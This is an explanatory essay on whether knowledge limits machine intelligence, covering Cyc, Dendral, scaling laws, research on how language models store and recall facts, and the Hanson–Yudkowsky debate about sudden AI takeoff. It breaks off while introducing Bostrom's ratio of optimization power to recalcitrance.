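# Does the amount of knowledge a machine holds limit its intelligence?

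## What does it mean to say that knowledge is the bottleneck?

In 1993 R. V. Guha and Douglas Lenat wrote that the central assumption behind their project, Cyc, if it had one, had to do with "Content being the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI". Cyc was a large collection of statements about the world that Lenat's team wrote by hand in a formal language, so that a program could draw conclusions from them. Content here means what a system knows, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. Guha and Lenat contrasted it with what they called AIR (architecture, implementation, representation), which is roughly the system's design. They thought researchers could get only so far by adjusting the design of a system that knew almost nothing.

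Artificial intelligence has since changed methods, and the leading systems of 2026 are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing. The claim is still relevant because we can also ask whether a language model falls short for lack of knowledge or for lack of something else.

The claim that knowledge is the bottleneck needs a testable definition. A factor is a bottleneck if increasing it while the others stay fixed raises capability. If capability doesn't change, either there was already enough of that factor or a shortage of something else is preventing improvement. The bottleneck can also change, because once one factor has increased enough, another becomes the main limit.

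Guha and Lenat never ran this test or claimed to. They described Cyc as an engineering effort, not an experiment to settle a hypothesis, and they changed its language and code whenever a new assertion didn't fit. Because the architecture grew along with the content, it would have been hard to attribute Cyc's success or failure to either one.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that gives probabilities to pieces of text. From the words so far it computes a probability for each word that could come next, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole passage:

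$$P(\text{the cat sat})=P(\text{the})\times P(\text{cat}\mid\text{the})\times P(\text{sat}\mid\text{the cat})$$

The upright bar means "given that the text so far is". A decent model of English gives "the cat sat" a much higher probability than "sat cat the". Strictly, the units are tokens, not words. Common words stay whole, and rarer ones are split into pieces. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens, including "Lei", "den" and the full stop.

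A neural network computes the probabilities through a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Models have from millions to more than a trillion parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. Pretraining can cover trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text or mark which sentences state facts. If the model comes to store the capital of France in its weights, it does so because that helped it predict the text. Developers then train the model in shorter stages to follow instructions and answer questions.

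The usual score in pretraining is the loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used loss to run the bottleneck test with numbers. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Loss fell smoothly with the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computation, each "when not bottlenecked by the other two". When they held either size or text fixed and increased the other, the returns diminished. The shape of the network (many thin layers or a few wide ones, for example) made a difference of only a few percent. That result may support Lenat's view, but it covers only variations within a single design, the transformer, and doesn't show that the choice of the transformer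 was unimportant.

Hoffmann and colleagues revised these laws in 2022, and van Duijn and colleagues give the later formula:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the parameter term is about 0.06 and the text term about 0.25. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.013, while doubling the text would lower it by about 0.044. Either doubling would take about the same computation, since the computation needed is roughly $6ND$, so GPT-3 was limited more by text than by size. For Meta's LLaMA-3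 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, doubling the text would lower the loss by about 0.015 and doubling the parameters by about 0.037, so size is the tighter limit. These figures are rough, because the constants come from one set of training runs and other models use different text and tokens, but one would expect the bottleneck to shift from text to size in a model with far more text and fewer parameters.

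This still doesn't test Guha and Lenat's claim. Tokens are not units of knowledge (a thousand copies of one encyclopedia article contain no more facts than one copy), parameters do more than store facts, and a model can predict text well without being good at everything people call intelligence.

### Bits, and two forms of content

The natural unit of knowledge is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Two yes-or-no questions can pick out one of four things, three can pick out one of eight, and in general it takes $\log_2 n$ bits to pick out one of $n$. Picking one city out of 200 takes about 7.6 bits. Seven questions are too few because they can distinguish only 128 cities, but eight can distinguish 256.

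Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to count what a model has learned. They invented people, gave each randomly chosen attributes, and trained models on the resulting biographies. Their options give the following count for one person, excluding the name.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
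| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |

The total is about 47.6 bits, the same figure that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives for biographies of this kind. The last row is worth a second look. Each invented person works where the employer has its headquarters, so anyone who knows the employer, and where each employer is based, can work the city out. It adds nothing to the count. A fact costs bits only to the extent that it doesn't follow from other things one already knows. (The count also assumes equally likely options. If most of these people had come from a single city, the birth city would have cost less on average.)

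The same bits can be structured or unstructured. Allen-Zhu and Li define a piece of knowledge as a triple of name, attribute and value, for example (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). This is structured because each item has a fixed position, so a simple program can find the birthday without understanding anything. The sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" contains the same information in unstructured form. To extract the birthday, a system has to interpret English, and when the next sentence begins with "She", it has to work out who that is. Cyc's statements were structured. Language models learn mostly from unstructured text, which exists in vast amounts because people write it for each other.

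Machines may also keep knowledge in different places. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, distinguishes knowledge in a model's weights (parametric knowledge), in its current input (the context window), and in an external store of documents or records, from which a search program can fetch passages into that input. Some stores keep plain text, while others keep structured records made from conversations, which are easier to index.

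### Capacity, supply and use

"The system knows too little" can mean that it has no room for more knowledge, that too little knowledge exists in a form it can learn from, or that it has the knowledge but can't use it. These are problems of capacity, supply and use. People often confuse them, but they require different remedies.

Capacity is the amount of knowledge a model can store. A language model stores knowledge in its parameters, which hold about two bits each by Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that better designs and training methods can pack skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters but can't do the same for facts that can't be inferred. For example, general knowledge may narrow the founding year of an institution to a span of about 500 years, but picking the right year within that span takes about nine more bits, which reasoning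 can't supply. If capacity is the bottleneck, a larger model trained on the same text should know more.

The supply of knowledge depends on which forms the system can learn from. A library offers a lot to a program that learns from prose but almost nothing to one that accepts only formal statements. Guha and Lenat's claim is mostly about supply, and Lenat extended it in *When Will Machines Learn?*, where he called the lack of a knowledge base like Cyc "the major bottleneck to automated knowledge acquisition". On this view, a machine needs a good deal of knowledge before it can acquire more by itself, so people have to provide the first part by hand. For language models, the way to test whether supply is the bottleneck is to add new text while keeping the model the same size, as in the GPT-3 calculation above.

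From the outside, a model that fails to use a fact it has stored looks just like one that never stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can't name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have stored the fact. But it may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, in which case it has stored the fact and couldn't recall it when asked the other way round.

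To separate the two cases, they tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the source text up to the point where the answer appears, could either continue with the answer or answer a question placed right after the text. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since "known" requires four correct answers and "encoded" only one. Developers also probably favour Wikipedia in pretraining, which makes it close to the best case for storage, so the result doesn't mean that models have room for every obscure fact. And when a fact is missing altogether, the method can't show whether the model lacked room for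 it or had too little training text about it. Still, in a large share of these failures the model had encoded the fact but couldn't recall it, and a bigger model isn't the obvious fix for that.

*KnowledgeBerg* (2026) divides the use of knowledge into awareness, which is recognising what knowledge a question needs, and application, which is reasoning correctly with it. It separates both from completeness, which is whether the model has the knowledge at all. A model's performance on the three can differ widely. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 12.16 out of 100 for completeness, yet it had the best accuracy on questions that require reasoning with such knowledge. No model did well on those questions, as the best accuracy was only 44.19%.

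Another way to run the bottleneck test is to leave the weights unchanged and put relevant knowledge into the model's input. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) reports that this consistently helped on science problems, even for models trained to reason at length. This result alone doesn't show whether the weights lacked the knowledge or the models failed to retrieve it. But more explicit reasoning also helped the models recall relevant knowledge, which suggests that at least some of it was already in the weights.

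### A film director and a multiplication

Suppose someone asks a model who directed *It Happened One Night*. The model can reliably answer "Frank Capra" only if it learned the fact in pretraining and kept it in its weights, or if a search program has put a page containing the fact in its input. It cannot deduce the answer from the title, the rules of English or the laws of logic. If it knows that the film is a 1934 Hollywood comedy, it can rule out most of the world's directors, but it still has to guess among the rest.

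A model asked for 4,837 × 2,961 may never have seen this product, but it can work it out. It can multiply 4,837 by 1, 60, 900 and 2,000, which gives 4,837, 290,220, 4,353,300 and 9,674,000, and add these up to get 14,322,357. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and it would make no sense to store a product for each when a times table and a rule for carrying give the same answers. The times table and the rule are also knowledge (the rule is procedural knowledge, knowing how as opposed to knowing that), so multiplication still requires a small amount of knowledge, which the model can reuse for every new pair of numbers.

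Models seem to calculate products rather than recall them. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models did very well at addition but very badly at multiplication unless they could write out long chains of intermediate steps. When they could, they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, far more than they would need to look up an answer. In a more extreme case, *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that networks with access to tools learned addition from five-digit examples, then added thousand-digit numbers without error. There are around $10^{2000}$ pairs of such numbers, so no memory could contain the answers. The tools account for some of this success, but the networks had to learn how to use them from short examples.

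The same difference appears in how models draw on their pretraining data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million sampled pretraining documents affected the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions (such as the name and height of the tallest mountain) and 40 simple mathematical ones (such as (7 − 4) × 7). The answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Documents that show how to do the calculation mattered instead, and a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type. The sample was a small part of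 the pretraining data and the mathematics was easy, so the result may not carry over to harder reasoning.

This is why a test of knowledge and a test of reasoning have to use different questions. To measure only what models have stored, Li excluded every question that a rule could answer, such as those involving arithmetic on years or alphabetical order. Most real questions need both knowledge and reasoning. For example, working out whether the director of *It Happened One Night* lived to see the Moon landing takes three facts and a comparison, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) therefore treats retrieving and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, and describes tasks by which of the two they rely on more.

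Extra time to think helps with recall as well as multiplication. Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step working recovered 40–65% of the facts that their models had encoded but could not produce directly. So an improvement from longer thinking doesn't prove that the model derived its answer. A better check is to change the question, because a model that can multiply can handle a pair of numbers it has never seen, but knowing that Capra directed one film doesn't help it name the director of another.

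## Why did Lenat and Feigenbaum put knowledge ahead of reasoning?

Multiplication takes little knowledge because one short rule covers 81 million cases. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that most hard tasks aren't like that. Lenat had started Cyc three years earlier. Feigenbaum, at Stanford, had helped to build Dendral, a chemistry program that supplied their best evidence. (They published a longer version of the paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991.)

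Lenat and Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly when the number of possibilities looks immense. A program can do this by searching, trying possibilities one after another, or by knowing enough to skip most of them. According to their Knowledge Principle, a system does a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge about that task. Because general advice such as "break the problem into parts" applies everywhere, it rules out very little. They accepted that somebody first had to find much of this knowledge by searching, but keeping the result usually takes far less work than searching again.

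Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a curve of a program's performance against the amount it knows, with three thresholds. The well-formedness threshold is the least knowledge needed to state the problem. From there, each new piece of knowledge adds more than the one before, up to the competence threshold, where the program performs like a typical practitioner. After that the gains shrink, because further knowledge mostly deals with rare cases. At the total expert threshold, the program can handle nearly all of those too. They estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to reach competence with 50 to 1,000 if/then rules, and to get much of the way to the total expert threshold with about as many again.

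Lenat and Feigenbaum's curve is a sketch, not based on measurements. Its claim is also more modest than the paper's motto, "knowledge is power". Knowledge is the bottleneck up to the competence threshold. Among experts, they wrote, knowledge and search are fairly evenly balanced, so a program at that level might gain as much from better search as from more facts.

### Dendral

Dendral worked out a molecule's structure from its formula and measurements of a sample. One of its problems was C₂₀H₄₃N, a formula that gives the number of each kind of atom but not how the atoms are joined. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported how many candidate structures remained as the program received each source of knowledge. The last two columns follow from their counts, with one bit for each halving of the list.

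| Knowledge added | Structures left | Factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology (limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | | |
| Valences | 14,715,814 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR | 1 | 1,074,648 | 20.0 |

An atom's valence is the number of bonds it forms, which is four for carbon, three for nitrogen and one for hydrogen. About a third of the structures fit these valences. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces, and rules of thumb for interpreting the weights eliminate more than nine-tenths of that third. First principles of chemistry eliminate 16% of the rest. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) produces signals that depend on each atom's surroundings, and the rules for reading them leave a single structure.

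In this half of the bottleneck test, more knowledge made the problem easier until there was nothing left to search. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that getting the same gain from faster machines would take 43 million processors, whereas in 1965 one could get it by asking the chemists. Specific knowledge also seems to have helped more than general knowledge, since first principles shortened the list by a sixth and the rules for one instrument shortened it a millionfold.

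Part of that contrast comes from the order of the table, which credits each source only with ruling out candidates that the earlier ones left. If the NMR rules had come first, the other sources might have looked useless. The NMR rules also needed a spectrum of the actual sample. Without one, a program with every rule would still have had about a million candidates, so the rules and the measurement together supplied the last 20 bits.

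A bigger limitation is that chemists had chosen Dendral's knowledge because they knew it was relevant to the problems it had to solve. Dendral shows that the right knowledge can replace an enormous search, but not how a program that knows millions of things about everything would find the few relevant to a given problem.

### Is knowledge all there is?

Lenat and Feigenbaum also used expert systems as evidence. These programs apply specialists' if/then rules. Mycin, a medical program, worked backwards from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used, worked forwards from the facts. Both methods are simple and exhaustive, so Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that the programs' power had to come from their rules.

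Lenat and Feigenbaum then made a bolder claim, the "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis. It holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure (the part of a program that decides what to do next). They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough for knowledge to be the bottleneck. They also argued that a strategy for deciding what to do next is itself knowledge, which a program can store and apply like any other.

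The second reason makes the hypothesis almost impossible to refute, because any better way to reason counts as more knowledge. The first reason could be wrong, and Cyc would test it.

### The Breadth Hypothesis and McCarthy's letter

Expert systems did well in their own fields but failed absurdly just outside them. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's example, a skin-disease program might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. They therefore proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, that a problem-solver in an unexpected situation often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant field. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then think of the circuit as plumbing and look for leaks, and finally shake it. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) imagined a stuck doctor who thinks of a disease as an enemy and considers how to contain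 it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis, and said that otherwise they would have called it the Breadth Principle. Most of their evidence came from language. For example, anyone who reads that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, though neither fact is stated.

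John McCarthy, who had long wanted programs to reason in logic from common-sense statements, replied to a draft of the paper in June 1987. He expected it to be a substantial contribution, but he pointed out that people had always accepted the need for specialised knowledge, so Lenat and Feigenbaum presumably meant something stronger. He also asked whether one could broaden an existing program. Mycin contained nothing about events in time, and it lacked the fact that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy asked whether its builders could add these facts as rules or would have to rewrite it from scratch, and whether everything would then need rewriting every five years. He guessed that Mycin needed a new foundation, but that its builders could probably keep its rules more or less intact. If that is right, one can't always add knowledge to a program without first changing its architecture.

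McCarthy's other example was a horse at a birthday party. Suppose a program has a frame for horses and another for children's parties, but nothing that connects the two. A frame is a record of a concept, with slots for its properties. If someone suggests giving the children rides, the program has to work out whether the horse is suitable for their ages, whether the others should watch while each child has a turn, and what to do about children who are frightened. To do this, it has to combine information from both frames and from others. McCarthy thought this required logic or something equivalent, and he found nothing about it in the paper.

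Cyc's history supports him. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) recall that Cyc started with frames and that its team gradually realised it needed a much more expressive language. For example, frames are poorly suited to representing what one government wants another to worry about. By the late 1980s the team was writing Cyc's knowledge in a formal logic that allows statements about other statements, and around 1990 a large rewrite undid some of the earlier progress.

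### The Catch 22

Writing all this knowledge down by hand is slow, and Lenat had already tried having a program learn it instead. AM, his program of 1976, began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to generalise any concept with very few examples. AM discovered prime numbers by itself, then ran out of interesting things to do. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new heuristics. It helped Lenat win a war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 (he credited himself with 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%), but after thousands of hours of computing in half a dozen fields, it too ran out of interesting things to do.

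Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that the programs had enough methods and computing time but had started with too little knowledge. They compared the programs to a campfire too small to set the forest alight. Their general rule, which they called a Catch 22, was that a system that starts out knowing little shouldn't be expected to learn a lot quickly.

This inference isn't safe, because nobody ran AM with the same methods and ten times the knowledge, as a test of the bottleneck would require. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown had also explained AM's successes differently. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and a small change to a mathematical function in Lisp often gives another sensible function, while a small change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. On this explanation, the fault was in the representation, which is part of the architecture. Eurisko had a new language designed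 to fix this and still ran out of discoveries, which does support the Catch 22. But two critics, Ritchie and Hanna, complained that Lenat's account of AM left unclear which parts of the program had produced its results, and he hadn't published the code.

Babies look like a counterexample, since they start with few facts and learn a great deal. Lenat and Feigenbaum answered that evolution has given babies brains well suited to learning about the world. That may be true, but it would mean that the brain's architecture does much of what the hand-written knowledge was supposed to do.

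### A million frames

The plan for Cyc had three stages, designed to get round the Catch 22. First, a team would write a large, broad knowledge base by hand. Once Cyc knew enough to understand text, it would take in knowledge from books and databases, which would be faster than writing it in by hand. At the limits of human knowledge, it would have to learn by discovery, which developers of language models are now attempting by other means. The first two stages might take about a decade each.

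All this depended on common knowledge being small enough to type in. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a knowledge base of under a million frames would be enough, and that it would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. That works out at roughly 24 minutes and $50 per frame. They had three estimates of the size:

- Cyc's planners expected to cover 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 frames each, which makes 900,000.
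- A Japanese dictionary project, EDR, counted 200,000 words and allowed one frame per word for each of a few languages. Five languages would make a million.
- Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, guessed that a person stores four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours that the paper allowed up to age 21, this makes 800,000.

The agreement between these estimates is less impressive than it looks, because each calculation multiplies by at least one guess (30 frames, a few languages, four memories), and 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep. Counts based on neurons or mental images gave much larger numbers, which Lenat and Feigenbaum set aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. They acknowledged these limits and said the way to settle the size was to build the knowledge base. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, Lenat says anyone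 with a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it.

### What Cyc became

The team went through encyclopedia articles and concentrated on what the writers had taken for granted. Lenat (1995) gives two examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

Lenat and Marcus describe the work behind a single sentence, in which someone leads a horse into a barn while its head is still wet. Readers know that the head belongs to the horse. The person entering the knowledge therefore notes that horses have heads and barns don't, then looks for the most general version that is still normally true, such as "animals have heads". They also add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. To tell Cyc that different kinds of living thing are distinct,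 the team gave it the standard biological classification and wrote one rule. Stating this separately for each pair of the 10,000 most common kinds would take around 100 million rules.

Even so, the knowledge base took 2,000 person-years, and by 2023 it held tens of millions of hand-written statements. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules and the cost at $200 million. The project took ten times the labour, four times the money (ignoring inflation) and four times as long as estimated in 1987. It isn't clear how far Cyc overshot its planned size, since one frame can hold many statements. The team couldn't have sped up the work by hiring more people either, because total output generally fell when Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc, experimented with larger teams.

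Reasoning also turned out to be a bigger problem than the 1987 paper had suggested. Cyc can work out that someone watching their daughter take her first step is probably smiling, using six rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". With only those six rules, the argument takes a handful of steps, but Cyc has to find them among tens of millions. A general theorem prover, which derives whatever follows from a set of logical statements, could do this in principle, but when Cyc used one as a last resort, it ran out of time more than a million times in a row. The team switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

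Cyc relied instead on special-purpose reasoners, of which it had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them works out in advance which places lie inside which others, so Cyc can find in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its builders asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner as a result.

Lenat could have counted all of this as knowledge, since the shortcuts came from experts. But the reasoners are programs, some with their own ways of representing facts, and without them Cyc couldn't have used its statements at a practical speed. So it's hard to argue that by 1987 researchers understood reasoning well enough for knowledge to be the only bottleneck. Dendral had avoided the speed problem because its builders had already picked out the relevant chemistry.

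Cyc found some uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers used it to look for chains of causes that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. Many of these links were spurious. The chains implied further predictions, which the researchers could check against patient records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's backers now considered it ready.

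In 1990 Lenat expected Cyc to be ready for the second stage, learning by reading, in about 1995. In 1995 he expected it to be ready within another ten years. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Tsai (2025) quotes Liu's verdict that the breakthrough never came. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked every new rule by hand, and they conceded that Cyc often didn't understand ordinary language well enough.

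Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds that outsiders can't easily judge how extensive a proprietary knowledge base is. Cyc may have fallen short because it still held too little knowledge, or because it reasoned too slowly over what it held. The public record doesn't show which, and only the first explanation would leave the Breadth Hypothesis unchallenged.

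### Reading without the first stage

Meanwhile, other researchers had skipped the first stage and started on the second by training language models on ordinary text. Lenat and Feigenbaum had included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes they did not expect to come true. By 2023, Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that ChatGPT could chat about almost anything and that Cyc could not match it.

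This refutes the claim that people must write a seed by hand before a machine can learn from text, but it doesn't entirely refute the Catch 22, which was about learning *quickly*. Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and perhaps a model that started with some knowledge would need less.

Lenat also argued that text leaves out common sense. People rarely write that cats can breathe, or that everyone believes they can, because there is no need to. He and Marcus reported that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. One chatbot's mistake in 2023 isn't strong evidence about what a model can learn from text. Cyc's own team also got much of the system's common sense from text, by asking what a reader must already know to understand sentences like the one about the wet horse. A model will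 predict such sentences better if its weights capture the same facts, so it can learn some things from text that nobody writes down.

By then Lenat wanted to combine the two methods, with language models translating English into Cyc's logic. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, the result looked almost right at first, but it had the date doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus still thought repairing such a translation might be easier for Cyc than starting from the English alone.

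Cyc's defenders argue that its principle remains valid even though its method did not last. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, insisted that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", though he didn't expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it. The economist Robin Hanson has also defended Cyc. But the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in his review of the 1991 paper, doubted that such a store of statements would amount to understanding. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) asks how far a user would get with something simpler than Cyc, but still maintains that the lack of large common-sense knowledge bases is holding back practical applications.

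Sowa (2026), in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, writes that he and Lenat agreed on the fundamental issues, but that since 2000 he and a colleague have put more effort into deriving knowledge from existing sources than into writing it by hand. This is a fair defence of the Knowledge Principle, which doesn't depend on where the knowledge comes from. It also gives the other side an argument, because Cyc's team spent four decades trying to get enough knowledge into a machine, and a different way of learning eventually got far more in.

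## Does intelligence come from what a system knows or from how it learns?

AM and Eurisko may have run out of discoveries because they knew too little, or because their design was flawed. In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its dangers, argued about this on a blog they shared. They later published the exchange as a book, with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

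Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how suddenly machines might overtake people. Yudkowsky thought that one system was likely to improve within weeks or even hours until it was far more capable than anything else in the world, which they called "foom". Hanson thought this was possible but much less likely. The role of knowledge mattered to this dispute because one team can find a better design suddenly, whereas a large body of knowledge normally takes many people a long time to build.

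### Hanson's case for content

Yudkowsky had written that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then wasted his life on Cyc. But Lenat had started Cyc because of what he learned from Eurisko, and Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take that lesson seriously. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so architecture matters less than most researchers think.
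2. People therefore have to write knowledge down by hand until a program knows enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.
3. Researchers can't do this if they start every project from scratch, so they have to combine their work in large shared collections.
4. A team with a clever new design would still lack the knowledge, so a sudden jump caused by a new design is less likely.

Hanson therefore predicted that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. He also predicted that programs that could use Cyc should arrive well before programs that could read books, because Cyc's statements are easier to parse than ordinary writing. One reader of the blog questioned the second prediction, and it has since proved wrong, as language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might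 have too little content, the wrong kind of content, or content in the wrong format.

The fourth step has a different problem. Even if knowledge is the bottleneck, progress has to be gradual only if programs acquire knowledge gradually. If the knowledge already exists and programs only lack a way to absorb it, a new design could let them absorb a lot of it at once.

Hanson also had a reason, independent of Lenat, to expect gradual progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compared intelligence to a large set of tools, most of them useful for only some jobs. Most innovation consists of small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Hanson expected AI to improve in the same way. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which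 looks much too cautious now.

### Yudkowsky's case for regeneration

Yudkowsky's first reply to Hanson mostly listed the titles of five of his earlier essays. One of them, *Artificial Addition* (2007), is about an imaginary world where people add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their philosophers write down facts such as "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen", and their calculators look up sums in a table that experts have typed in. A table for numbers from zero to a hundred needs 10,201 entries, and one that goes up to a thousand needs about a million. Their ideas for improving the calculators include typing in a bigger table, evolving an adding machine, and building a program that understands English and can pick up sums from the web. None of these ideas involves finding out what addition is. Anyone who did find out could write a short procedure that produces every entry in the table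 and every sum missing from it.

In *Truly Part of You*, another of the five, Yudkowsky turned this into a test of whether you could work out a piece of knowledge again after losing it. He thought he could find a proof of Pythagoras' theorem if he forgot every one he knew. He was less sure that he would notice there was anything to prove if he forgot the theorem as well, but he thought he could work it out if someone gave him a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and told him that he could calculate the third. A person who fails this test has a copy of the knowledge but lacks whatever produced it, which could also produce more.

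He also thought that the English words in a database like Cyc make the program seem to understand more than it does. If someone replaced "cat" with a meaningless label such as G1757 throughout, the program would run exactly as before. One reader replied that this matters less in a large database. If the database also describes the shape of G1757's pupils, what pupils are part of and what eyes do, only one thing in the world may fit the description, much as a long enough coded message has only one sensible solution.

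The regeneration argument works very well for addition, where a short rule produces every fact, but much less well for facts such as who directed *It Happened One Night*. A doctor or lawyer relies on thousands of facts of that kind. Hanson also doubted that Lenat's team would disagree with the essays' main points. The regeneration argument does show that a list of facts, however long, doesn't include a way to find the next one.

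### Chimpanzees and Go

Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to illustrate the role of architecture. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. By his figure, chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA, and their brains are far more sophisticated than Cyc, so he concluded that Cyc wasn't close to understanding such a sentence either. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do, so researchers may not have to reproduce a chimpanzee's abilities first.

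In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human language and culture seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear difference in architecture. If that's right, much of the difference between people and chimpanzees may come from the knowledge people pass on to each other. But chimpanzees can't simply take in that knowledge, so the improvements to the brain still matter a great deal.

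Another participant in 2008 gave the example of Go. Hundreds of books could help a motivated reader become a strong amateur, yet no program played at that level. The participant concluded that the hard part is turning information into something a system can use, rather than acquiring it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. It needed no human knowledge of strategy, but it still had to acquire a great deal of knowledge about Go, which it stored in its weights. Self-play worked because the rules of Go determine who has won each game, but it can't teach a program facts such as who directed a film.

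### Could a machine catch up by reading?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how Hanson could be right about knowledge and still wrong about sudden jumps. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the argument in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

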